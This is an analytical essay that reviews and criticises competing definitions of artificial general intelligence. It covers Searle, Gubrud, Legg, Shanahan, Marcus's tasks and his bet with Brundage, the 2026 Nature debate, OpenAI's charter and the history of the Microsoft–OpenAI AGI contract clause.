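Morris and colleagues quote John Searle's description of strong AI under a heading about systems that possess consciousness. They grant that strong AI might be one path to AGI, but they object that a definition requiring consciousness would be impractical because scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious.

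Strong AI, however, is a thesis about whether running a program can be enough for having a mind, and was never proposed as a definition of AGI. It sets no requirement on how many tasks the machine can do or how well, so a program that understood a few simple stories and could do nothing else would prove it true. Searle's argument also concerned intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something, more directly than consciousness.

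Searle's thought experiment assumes that the room gives good answers. Someone who accepts his argument can therefore believe that machines will one day do every human job without understanding any of it. Doing the work and having a mind are different things, even if they turn out to go together, and this seems a better reason to leave understanding and consciousness out of a definition of AGI than the lack of a way to detect them.

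The objection about detection is weaker because it also applies to generality, which Morris and colleagues want to keep. Generality is hard to measure too, and they have not fixed a set of tasks for measuring it. Being hard to measure is a good reason to drop a requirement only if the definition can do without it, which depends on what the definition is for. A definition based on capabilities helps a regulator worried about cyberattacks, who needs to know what a system can do, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether a system can suffer and so needs to know whether it is conscious.

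Turing had already answered a version of the demand for consciousness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme reading of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would apply to other people, but we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He accepted that consciousness is mysterious but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before judging how well a machine plays the imitation game. The convention is easier to defend for people than for language models, because other people have brains like ours. A language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing about feelings and could reproduce it without having feelings.

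For this reason some researchers look for indicators of consciousness in how a system works, instead of relying on what it says. In a 2023 report that Morris and colleagues cite, Patrick Butlin and colleagues listed the features that several scientific theories of consciousness treat as important, such as a workspace that makes information available to all parts of the system at once. They checked AI systems for these features and found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time. An assessment like this can raise or lower one's confidence that a system is conscious, but it can't settle the question, because the theories disagree. It also assumes that the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness, which someone persuaded by Searle would reject. Morris and colleagues are therefore right that there is still no agreed method for detecting consciousness.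 They add that research into the inner workings of neural networks may eventually make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures could matter to future definitions.

### Gubrud's comparison with the brain

Gubrud, unlike the other two, was defining AGI. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can learn general knowledge and draw conclusions from it, and could take over virtually any part of industrial or military work that would otherwise depend on human intelligence. The first condition compares the machine with a brain, and the others concern what it can do.

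Morris and colleagues recognise both elements but object to the comparison with the brain, which they read as an emphasis on processes. Gubrud answered much of this objection in his next sentence, where he wrote that such systems may be modelled on the brain but do not have to be, and that they need not be "conscious" or have any other competence that their work doesn't require. His criterion was whether they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. He rejected both consciousness and imitation of the brain as requirements 26 years before Morris and colleagues did.

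Complexity and speed are really quantities rather than processes, and a machine could match the brain on both while working quite differently. Gubrud may have included them because people were using such comparisons to predict when AI would arrive. In the same paper, he extrapolated the growth of computer power and concluded that computers should equal human brains, for the same cost, within a few decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the expected progress of hardware, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

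Comparing a system's complexity and speed with the brain's may help with forecasting, but it is a poor requirement for AGI. A fairly simple program that could run a mine, fly an aeroplane and plan a battle would not be an AGI by the letter of Gubrud's definition, although it would have all the military consequences that worried him. A computer as complex and fast as a brain would meet the requirement even if it had no useful software and could do no work.

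Morris and colleagues also want to drop the comparison with the brain, but their argument is weaker. They point to the success of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer calculates how relevant each piece of a text is to the others, and it learns language mainly by predicting enormous amounts of text, which is not how a child learns to speak. They infer that AGI does not inherently require processes like the brain's.

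But they did not think that any of these models had achieved AGI. The success of transformers in 2023 showed that a machine could do some tasks well without learning as people do. The models still lacked other abilities, however, which might have depended on something more like a brain. The argument gets stronger as transformers master more of these abilities.

It also conflates two meanings of "necessary". Engineers might find that they cannot build an AGI without copying some feature of the brain, though the success of transformers is evidence against that. But no engineering result can settle whether likeness to a brain should be part of what "AGI" means. The definition should leave out this requirement because it would exclude a transformer that did every human job, even though such a machine would have nearly all the effects that make people care about AGI.

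Gubrud's capability clause deserves more attention than Morris and colleagues give it. It is stricter than their own starting point, which is a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. A machine that could do nine out of ten industrial jobs might meet their description but would fail Gubrud's, which requires essentially all of them. His clause is also narrower, because it covers only industry and war and excludes tasks such as writing novels or comforting the bereaved.

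Gubrud also noticed that machines with human abilities would not get tired or need breaks, and that their owners could copy them "without a 20-year educational process". He concluded that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. A task-by-task comparison of one machine with one person would not show these advantages.

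## The reviewed definitions based on tasks, learning and breadth

Legg and Goertzel, Murray Shanahan, Gary Marcus, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig define AGI by what a machine can do, without comparing it to a brain or requiring it to have a mind. They disagree about whether the machine must already have the abilities or only be able to acquire them, and about how often it may fail.

### What people can typically do

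Morris and colleagues credit Legg and Goertzel with describing AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This description fits Legg's view better than Goertzel's. Goertzel's 2007 book defined AGI without mentioning people, and he considers the human level arbitrary. Legg used almost the same wording in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he added "possibly more".

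Morris and colleagues point out that the definition covers only non-physical tasks, so a machine without a robot body can qualify. They object that it leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

Whether a system counts as an AGI can depend on what a definition means by "people". In an office of ten, for example, everyone might be able to follow a story, plan a journey and write a polite letter, while each person also has one skill the other nine lack, such as translating Portuguese, auditing accounts or writing software. A system with all the shared abilities and none of the special ones would be only one skill short of matching any one person in the office, but it couldn't do most of the office's work. It has a good claim to be an AGI if "people" means a typical individual, but hardly any if it means people collectively.

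Legg has since distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he calls a system a minimal AGI if it can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. A full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, so his forecast for "AGI" could differ by several years depending on which one he meant.

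The distinction between minimal and full AGI helps specify which people a system is compared with, since minimal AGI refers to most people and full AGI includes the most accomplished, but it leaves the tasks unspecified. Legg explained on the podcast that performance is much easier to measure on something specific, because one can build a test for it, whereas AGI is by definition not about doing a specific thing.

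The definition also gives too little support for the conclusion that AGI needs no body. People typically walk, cook and drive, but the word "cognitive" excludes these tasks, and no reason is given. Many jobs also mix cognitive and physical ability. A cook, for example, has to plan the order of the dishes as well as chop the onions.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

Shanahan's definition, from his 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, describes an AI that can learn "as broad a range of tasks as a human" and is not built for particular jobs. Morris and colleagues praise it for requiring learning, which they count as a metacognitive ability, and mention no faults.

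An office system that has a thousand skills but can never learn another might satisfy Legg's definition, depending on the list of tasks, but it could not satisfy Shanahan's. A system that starts with almost no skills but can learn any of those thousand from a few days of instruction could satisfy Shanahan's. The first system would be far more useful at the start, but only the second could adapt if the government replaced its tax forms with something quite different. Taken literally, Shanahan's definition would even include a machine with the abilities of a newborn baby, since a baby can learn whatever people can learn.

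The two definitions become more similar if learning counts as one of the tasks. People can typically learn a new card game, so a machine that couldn't would be unable to do something that people typically can. Similarly, Legg and Hutter left learning out of their definition of intelligence because they thought success in many environments already implied it.

Testing whether a system has a skill is different from testing whether it can acquire one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, measure skill rather than intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. A model that scores well on a law exam may have worked out the answers or may have trained on thousands of similar questions. To check Shanahan's requirement, an examiner has to give the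 system something unfamiliar and see whether it improves.

The definition doesn't specify how much time or help the learner may have, or make clear who the learner is. Engineers can train neural networks for a huge variety of tasks, but each finished network may do only one, so much of the breadth belongs to the engineers and their training method. A language model can learn a task from examples in its instructions. Unless someone saves those instructions, it usually loses this ability when the conversation ends, whereas an employee has to remember how to do the job from one day to the next.

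Morris and colleagues argue that a system must be able to learn new skills to be general, because developers can't prepare it for every possible use in advance. This requirement is compatible with defining AGI by capabilities instead of processes, because an examiner can observe from outside whether the system learns, and the system doesn't have to learn the way a child does.

### Marcus's definition and his five tasks

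Marcus used AGI as shorthand for any intelligence that is "flexible and general", with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Morris and colleagues like this definition because it covers both generality and performance. They take "flexible" to mean able to learn new skills, which Shanahan's definition also requires.

"Reliability" is the most important addition, because a system can look competent at every part of a job and still be unable to do the whole job reliably. For example, a system that gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time will complete the whole job correctly only about 36% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and it never catches them.

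Marcus also proposed five tasks for judging success in 2022, the year in which he and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa challenged Elon Musk to a bet on the future of AI. They made the offer in Fortune, where Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, named the stake in their title. Marcus's tasks were to:

- understand a film
- understand a novel
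- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form.

The cooking task is a variant of the Coffee Test, which Morris and colleagues trace to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in 2010. A machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, which means finding the coffee, a mug and water, and working out how to use whatever equipment is there. Almost any adult can manage this, but a fixed routine would fail because every kitchen is different.

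Morris and colleagues welcome the combination of a definition and a benchmark, but doubt that passing the five tasks would be enough for AGI. The tasks leave out most of what people do, including teaching, negotiating and looking after a sick relative. A company could also build five specialised programs and another that sends each request to the right one. This system would pass all five tasks but might fail at any other, so it would lack the flexibility that Marcus's definition requires.

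Two of the tasks are also harder than the definition requires. Most people can't translate a proof into symbolic form, and few professional programmers write 10,000 lines without a bug. A machine could fail both tasks and still be as resourceful and reliable as an ordinary person.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus later fixed some of these faults in a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the bet is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. They described four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability, and four as at the limit of what the most proficient humans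 can do.

| Task | Human standard | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film | Ordinary adult | Know when to laugh, explain the plot and characters, and invent nothing |
| Read a new mainstream novel | Ordinary adult | Answer questions reliably, including ones that go beyond the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Ordinary adult | Match the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries, with no obvious fabrications |
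| Learn almost any new video game | Ordinary adult | Master the basics within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles |
| Write legal briefs | Expert | Argue persuasively without inventing any cases |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | Work from a plain-language description or with a non-expert, and do more than join existing libraries together |
| Write books | The most proficient | Reach Pulitzer standard in fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement |
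| Write screenplays | The most proficient | Reach Oscar standard, with little or no human involvement |
| Make scientific discoveries | The most proficient | Change a field at Nobel level, with little or no human involvement |
| Convert proofs into symbolic form | The most proficient | Succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics |

Ten completely separate systems would not count. Some tailoring is allowed, since even a talented writer needs to have seen a film before writing a screenplay, but it has to be modest. Marcus and Brundage suggest about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks per task. A panel of judges will decide, which may take months.

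If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, someone betting only for the money would need to be more than 91% confident to take Brundage's side. Marcus and Brundage say that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and don't reveal Marcus's.

The threshold of eight is more demanding than it looks, because the ordinary and expert tasks add up to only six, so a winning AI must also do two of the four hardest. A system that matched ordinary adults and good professionals at everything would lose the bet for Brundage, although it would clearly be a minimal AGI in Legg's sense. An ordinary adult could probably do at most four of the tasks. Marcus and Brundage reasonably agree that eight would be "strong evidence" of generality, but a score of seven would be poor evidence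 against it.

The bet is undecided because it runs until the end of 2027. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a small group of 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance of winning. But forecasters on the same site also gave AI a 99% chance of answering questions reliably about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance of converting arbitrary proofs. They evidently expected AI to manage some of the tasks, but doubted that it would manage eight by the deadline. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's own prediction that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025.

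The evidence by 2026 was uneven. AI had advanced quickly in mathematics, which bears on the discovery task. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster describes "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI" by the middle of the year. In January the forecaster had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The news seemed to refute this prediction, but the case was more ambiguous on a closer look. Even a paper in a top journal would rarely change its field. Success at proving theorems is also encouraging for the conversion task, but the bet requires AI to translate proofs that people have written, which is a different skill, and to do so for 20 papers without a single failure.

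The same forecaster had predicted the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI could complete with a 50% success rate. The prediction already looked too low by early March. But a 50% success rate isn't reliable, so this progress doesn't show that AI can consistently write long programs without bugs.

Whether models can write legal briefs and obituaries depends largely on whether they have stopped hallucinating (presenting invented facts as true). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which discusses a February 2026 *Nature* article, reproduces the article's claim that hallucination is becoming less common. Fewer hallucinations would help with both tasks, but a single invented case is enough to spoil a brief.

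The film, novel and game tasks need new material, because a model may already have read reviews of an old film or a guide to an old game, which would make its score weak evidence of ability. Judging books and screenplays depends on taste, so judges could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether its novel deserves a Pulitzer.

### The claim that language models are already general

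By Marcus's standards, the chatbots of 2023 were a long way from AGI, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that its most important parts had already arrived. They found the leading models general in five ways: the models covered a range of topics, performed a range of tasks, worked in a range of languages, handled several kinds of input and output, such as text and images, and were "instructable", meaning they could learn a task from a description or a few examples.

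Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the last ability especially important. In one of their examples, a user asks a model for "equiantonyms", pairs of words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". Like a person, these models could start looking for equiantonyms as soon as someone explained the term, even if they had never seen it before. Earlier systems could do only the tasks their engineers had envisioned, even when trained on several at once. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig saw the ability to attempt anything a user can describe as a real break between narrow and general intelligence.

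They acknowledged that the models invented citations and made simple mistakes in arithmetic, but compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was general because people could program it to do many things. They argued that fixing every flaw in the models would require a superintelligence.

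Marcus (2023) disputed the claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, comparing it to Marvin Minsky's apparent hope in the 1960s that researchers could solve computer vision in a summer. Morris and colleagues were more sympathetic, and replied only that generality must come with enough performance.

This reply oversimplifies the disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did make a claim about performance. They wrote that the models could perform "competently" at almost any information task that people can do, provided one can put the task into words and measure the result. The dispute is therefore about how good a system must be, and perhaps how good these models were, as well as whether performance matters at all.

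The comparison with ENIAC doesn't help them much here. A slow computer running a correct program will eventually produce the same answer as a fast one, but a model that gets a sum wrong has made an error rather than taken longer to reach the right answer. It might correct itself if it checks its work, but then its generality depends on how reliably it can check.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also give evidence against their own view. They note that models could pass law and medical exams without being qualified to practise, because developers often tune them closely to the kinds of question in the test. Examiners can assume that a person who passes has a broad range of related abilities, but they can't assume this about a model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude that researchers need better tests. The same observation also makes it harder to infer that a model has a wide range of usable abilities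 because it covers a wide range of topics.

They agree with Morris and colleagues about what kind of evidence should count. They distinguish between critics who insist that an AGI must be built in a certain way and critics who predict that some method won't work. They think passing a well-constructed test should answer both, and that if passing isn't enough, someone should improve the test.

### The argument in Nature

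*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* renewed this argument for a later generation of models. In this invited comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks concluded that current language models are AGIs by reasonable standards. They started from the idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Erika Johnson's description for UC San Diego, they required both breadth (abilities in several domains) and depth (strong performance within them). So they accepted the condition that Morris and colleagues had insisted on in reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig.

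Chen and his co-authors then listed what general intelligence does not require. It doesn't have to be perfect, since even experts make mistakes in their own fields, or cover everything, since no individual can do every cognitive task. It also doesn't have to work like a human mind or exceed human ability. They thought people often demand superintelligence from machines when they only mean to ask for general intelligence.

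They also rejected three specific requirements. A general intelligence doesn't need a body, since people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking lost none of his intelligence when he could hardly move. It doesn't need to set its own goals, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. It doesn't need to learn efficiently either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength is as good at chess as one who reached it in a year.

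They proposed three levels of increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single test. The first consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third includes revolutionary scientific discoveries, and it can't be a requirement because few people have made one. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and argued that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

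### Disputes over the definition

Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that the starting definition is circular. If a "cognitive" task is one that requires intelligence, then defining intelligence by cognitive tasks explains nothing. Legg's definition has the same problem. Morris and colleagues avoid it by using "cognitive" to mean non-physical, but the list of tasks then includes some that hardly require intelligence, such as copying out a telephone number.

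Feser, a philosopher, also complains that the definition is too broad because it doesn't distinguish real intelligence from mimicry. He thinks that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, and that computers only simulate this. A reader of his blog replied that computers able to do every job and make major discoveries without help would have enormous consequences whether or not they were "really" intelligent. This reply seems right if the purpose of defining AGI is to anticipate those consequences, but Feser's objection still matters to someone who wants to know whether a machine understands anything.

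Daniel Story pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then reject the demand for a body as biased towards humans. They could fix this inconsistency by restricting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. The Hawking example would partly support that restriction, since it shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing most movement. But Hawking grew up able to move, so the example doesn't show that a system could acquire general intelligence without ever having acted in the world.

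The chess example has a similar gap, because it concerns a skill that the players already have, and how long they took to learn doesn't affect how good they are now. Shanahan's definition concerns tasks that the system has yet to learn, and some of these come with few examples. A company that has just changed its procedures can't supply a million records of employees following the new ones, so a system that needed that many would fail at a task that a new employee could learn in a morning. Learning efficiency therefore matters to generality whenever data is scarce, even if it makes no difference to skills that a system already has.

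### Disputes over the evidence

Several critics object that good answers can't establish intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the idea that they can to functionalism, a theory of mind that he links to Turing. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a version of the look-up table objection on Daily Nous. He argued that we infer intelligence in other people partly because we know they are human and so probably produce their answers much as we do. We have less reason to infer intelligence in a machine that we know works differently.

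Vannacci (2026) develops this asymmetry in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that we already have a sufficient explanation for what language models do, which is that developers have optimised them statistically to predict text, but no comparable explanation of human behaviour that leaves intelligence out. In his view, establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

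This standard would rule out any machine that engineers understood. It would also rule out people if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the activity of neurons, but such an explanation would not mean that humans had never been intelligent. Explaining how a system produces its answers can show what its intelligence consists of rather than disprove it. This objection does not apply to Maudlin's more modest claim, because knowing a system's mechanism can still help to predict where it will fail.

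Marcus again took the opposing side in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where he, Quattrociocchi and Capraro accuse Chen and his co-authors of confusing benchmark scores with flexibility and reliability. Developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or very similar material, so a model can score well and then do much worse on slightly different problems. The three cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. This suggests the models were relying on something other than the medical facts.

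They also describe an experiment on judging whether news sources are reliable. Models often reached the same final classifications as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. This finding bears on Chen and his co-authors' defence of the models, which is that humans make mistakes too. Two systems with equal error rates can differ greatly in usefulness if only one lowers its confidence when it is likely to be wrong. An accountant who knows no medicine, for example, will usually send a patient to a doctor.

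Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this experiment as evidence that researchers must look beyond behaviour to the underlying mechanisms. But overconfidence is a behaviour, and a test can detect it by giving credit for well-placed doubt. They also cite Legg and Hutter for the original standard of general intelligence, which they accuse others of weakening. However, Legg and Hutter measured only success across environments, so even a giant look-up table would meet their standard if it succeeded widely enough. Their work therefore supports requiring flexibility but not a particular mechanism.

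The more specific complaints depend on what models could do at the time. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models struggled with long-horizon reasoning and relied heavily on people to set up and correct their work. They discounted AI's solutions to some open mathematical problems, citing the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these mainly reflected a rapid search through existing techniques. Such claims can become outdated within months, as the forecasts in Planned Obsolescence did. The demand for reliability lasts longer because critics can apply it to each new model.

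Chen and his co-authors also object to standards that come from business. According to Johnson, they think that industry leaders often demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries because these would be profitable, although nobody demands them of an individual. They regard speed, efficiency and profit as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it. They are right that a system can be intelligent without making money. But an employer who asks how often a system gets the work right is also asking about its performance, and ordinary workers have to meet that standard too.

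## The reviewed definitions based on economic results

Two of the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues reviewed rely on business standards, which Chen and his co-authors wanted to keep out of the definition of general intelligence. OpenAI's charter compares machines with people at economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed checking whether a machine can make a large profit.

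### The charter, term by term

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every term in this definition is open to interpretation, although it sounds more concrete than a comparison with human intelligence.

"Highly autonomous" could describe what a system is able to do alone or what its owner lets it do alone. For example, a program might be able to run a company's accounts without help, while the company still requires a manager to approve each payment. If autonomy meant permission, an employer could stop a system from being an AGI just by supervising it, so it makes more sense to read "autonomous" as describing ability. The charter still doesn't specify whether the system must be able to work alone for an hour or a year.

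"Outperform" doesn't specify in what respect the system must be better. It is unclear, for example, whether a translation program outperforms a professional if it is much faster and cheaper but slightly less accurate. "Humans" could mean the average person in an occupation or the best one. Morris and colleagues match the charter's threshold to "Exceptional AGI" on their scale, two levels above "Competent AGI", where they put Legg's and Shanahan's definitions. This assumes a demanding reading of "humans". If beating the average worker is enough, the charter's definition also belongs at the Competent level, which starts at the median skilled adult.

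Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work depends on whether one counts jobs or wages. Suppose an economy consists of 60 care workers who earn $30,000 a year each and 40 software engineers who earn $90,000 each. A system that outperforms all the engineers and none of the care workers would outperform people in 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for two thirds of all wages, so it would be an AGI only if work is measured by wages.

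What counts as "economically valuable" also changes over time, partly because of AI. When machines make a kind of work very cheap, people may spend less on it, and work that only humans can do then makes up a larger share of the economy. A system could therefore take over one occupation after another without ever reaching "most" of the work that is valuable at the time. Wang noticed a similar problem with defining AI as whatever machines can't do yet. The charter could avoid this shifting standard by fixing the list of occupations and their weights at a certain date, such as 2018, but it doesn't.

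The charter doesn't exclude physical work either, and plumbing and nursing are valuable. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include such work, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2018, since a company can drop a research programme without changing its long-term goal.

Because the charter refers to "systems" in the plural, a hundred separate programs that each outperform people in one occupation might together satisfy it, although none of them would be general.

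Journalists have to resolve these ambiguities when they paraphrase the definition. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's AGI as a system capable of doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. This version excludes physical work, allows the system to merely match humans, and clearly requires only that it be capable of the work. Each interpretation is reasonable, but none is in the original sentence.

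### Ability and realised value

Morris and colleagues credit the charter with defining AGI without regard to how a system works, and with offering economic value as a possible measure of progress.

They also find two faults. The first is that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They concede that the economy may reward these indirectly, since creative people sell books and films and emotional intelligence might help someone succeed as a chief executive, but they doubt that this captures everything. The doubt seems justified, because comforting a grieving friend takes an ability that therapists charge for, but nobody pays the friend. A definition that counts only paid work would include this ability because therapists use it, but its weight would depend on how many people can afford therapy.

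The second fault is that a system has to be in use before anyone can realise its economic value. A system might be able to do important work and still earn nothing because of legal, ethical or social obstacles. Morris and colleagues think a system should only need the potential to do the work to count as AGI.

This objection depends on an uncharitable reading of the charter. The phrase "economically valuable work" specifies a kind of work, and does not require that a machine has been paid to do it. Auditing, for example, is valuable whether or not a company has hired a machine to do it. An examiner could give a system the books of a firm that human auditors have already checked, and compare its results with theirs without deploying the system. Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI promises to use any influence it obtains over "AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, which suggests that a system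 can be an AGI before anyone deploys it.

However, the charitable reading weakens one of the strengths that Morris and colleagues saw. Wages, sales and profits are convenient measures because the economy already produces the figures, but they measure systems in use. If the charter is about ability, someone has to build a test, choose its tasks and decide how much each one counts.

### Measuring ability at paid work

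Such a test can give a system separate tasks from many occupations or whole projects of the kind that clients pay for. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, uses separate tasks from occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the same year, uses real freelance projects and measures how often a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

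The same system can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. One reason is that the second kind involves longer work, and a single serious mistake can spoil a whole project. The two kinds of test also include different types of work. An architectural model or an animation requires different software and skills from a written report, so a system that writes excellent reports may be unable to produce a usable model or animation.

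The two benchmarks also measure different aspects of quality. An expert comparing two reports may prefer the machine's because it is clearer and better organised. A client checks whether the work is complete and usable, and would reject elegant building plans that lacked a staircase.

Neither result would establish that a system meets the charter's definition. Both benchmarks leave out manual work, and both give the system a fairly well-defined assignment. Much of a good employee's value comes from noticing what needs doing, persuading colleagues, and remembering a customer's complaint months later. These abilities are hard to test without something close to a real job, so the best evidence that a system meets a definition based on ability may come from deployment, even though the definition doesn't require it.

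### What happened when the definition entered a contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement from that July, which said that OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The two companies therefore needed to know where "pre-AGI" ended. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), the 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The contract used the charter's definition almost word for word, but with "a highly autonomous system" in the singular.

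According to VentureBeat, OpenAI also said that the six members of its nonprofit board would apply the definition to determine when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's licence would not cover such a system. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the purpose was to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up with a single profit-driven company.

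This arrangement let OpenAI decide when Microsoft's contractual rights ended, using a definition with several possible readings. OpenAI stood to gain from a lenient reading and Microsoft from a strict one. As AI improved, a great deal of money came to depend on which reading was used, and Fortune reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration.

The companies had already tried to make the threshold more exact when Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023. The Decoder, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that they added a concept called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits that investors could claim. For Microsoft alone, this maximum was $92 billion at the time. The total for OpenAI's earliest investors was about $100 billion, according to another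 report by The Information that Willison quotes. Microsoft had to approve the method the board used to decide.

The reported clause required only that the AI be able to generate the profits, not that OpenAI earn them first. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* instead said that the systems "need to generate" the returns, and added that the threshold could be many years away because OpenAI was making a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. That delay would follow if OpenAI had to earn the profits first. If ability was enough, its board could in principle have made its case while the company was still losing money, provided Microsoft accepted the method. Morris and colleagues' distinction between potential and deployment could therefore have changed the date of AGI under the clause by years.

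A profit threshold is more exact than the charter's wording, but it is a much worse definition of AGI. A narrow system that only designed exceptionally good medicines might earn $100 billion, while a fully general system might be unable to if a competitor gave away something equally good. The threshold also depended on what the investors had negotiated. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's maximum later rose above $92 billion, so the standard for "Sufficient AGI" rose with it, for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

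The number may not have been meant to define AGI. The investors had agreed to a cap on their returns, and it makes some sense to end their exclusive rights once the technology can earn enough to pay them everything they are owed. The confusion comes from calling this condition a kind of AGI.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested a different economic standard while the companies were arguing over the clause. He dismissed claims that AGI was near as hype and said the real test would be growth of 10% a year in the world economy, according to The Decoder. Unlike the charter, this test clearly requires deployment. A system that could do every job would fail if governments banned it or if companies took twenty years to reorganise around it. Nadella's test is a reasonable way to find out whether AI has transformed the economy, but a slow and indirect way to find out what a machine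 can do. It was also convenient for Microsoft, whose rights would have lasted longer under a stricter standard.

### From an expert panel to fixed dates

In October 2025, the companies agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Less would now depend on the result, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. But the panel's confirmation would still end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030.

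A panel deals with the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer free itself from payments by announcing that it had achieved AGI, but it doesn't make the definition clearer. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* complained that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or even what they meant by AGI. If the panel had to apply the charter's wording, its members would have had no more guidance than anyone else on the questions about "most" and "outperform", and two honest panels could have reached opposite verdicts about the same system.

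In a joint statement that Willison dates to 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they dropped both. Microsoft (2026) announced the amended agreement on 27 April without mentioning AGI. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

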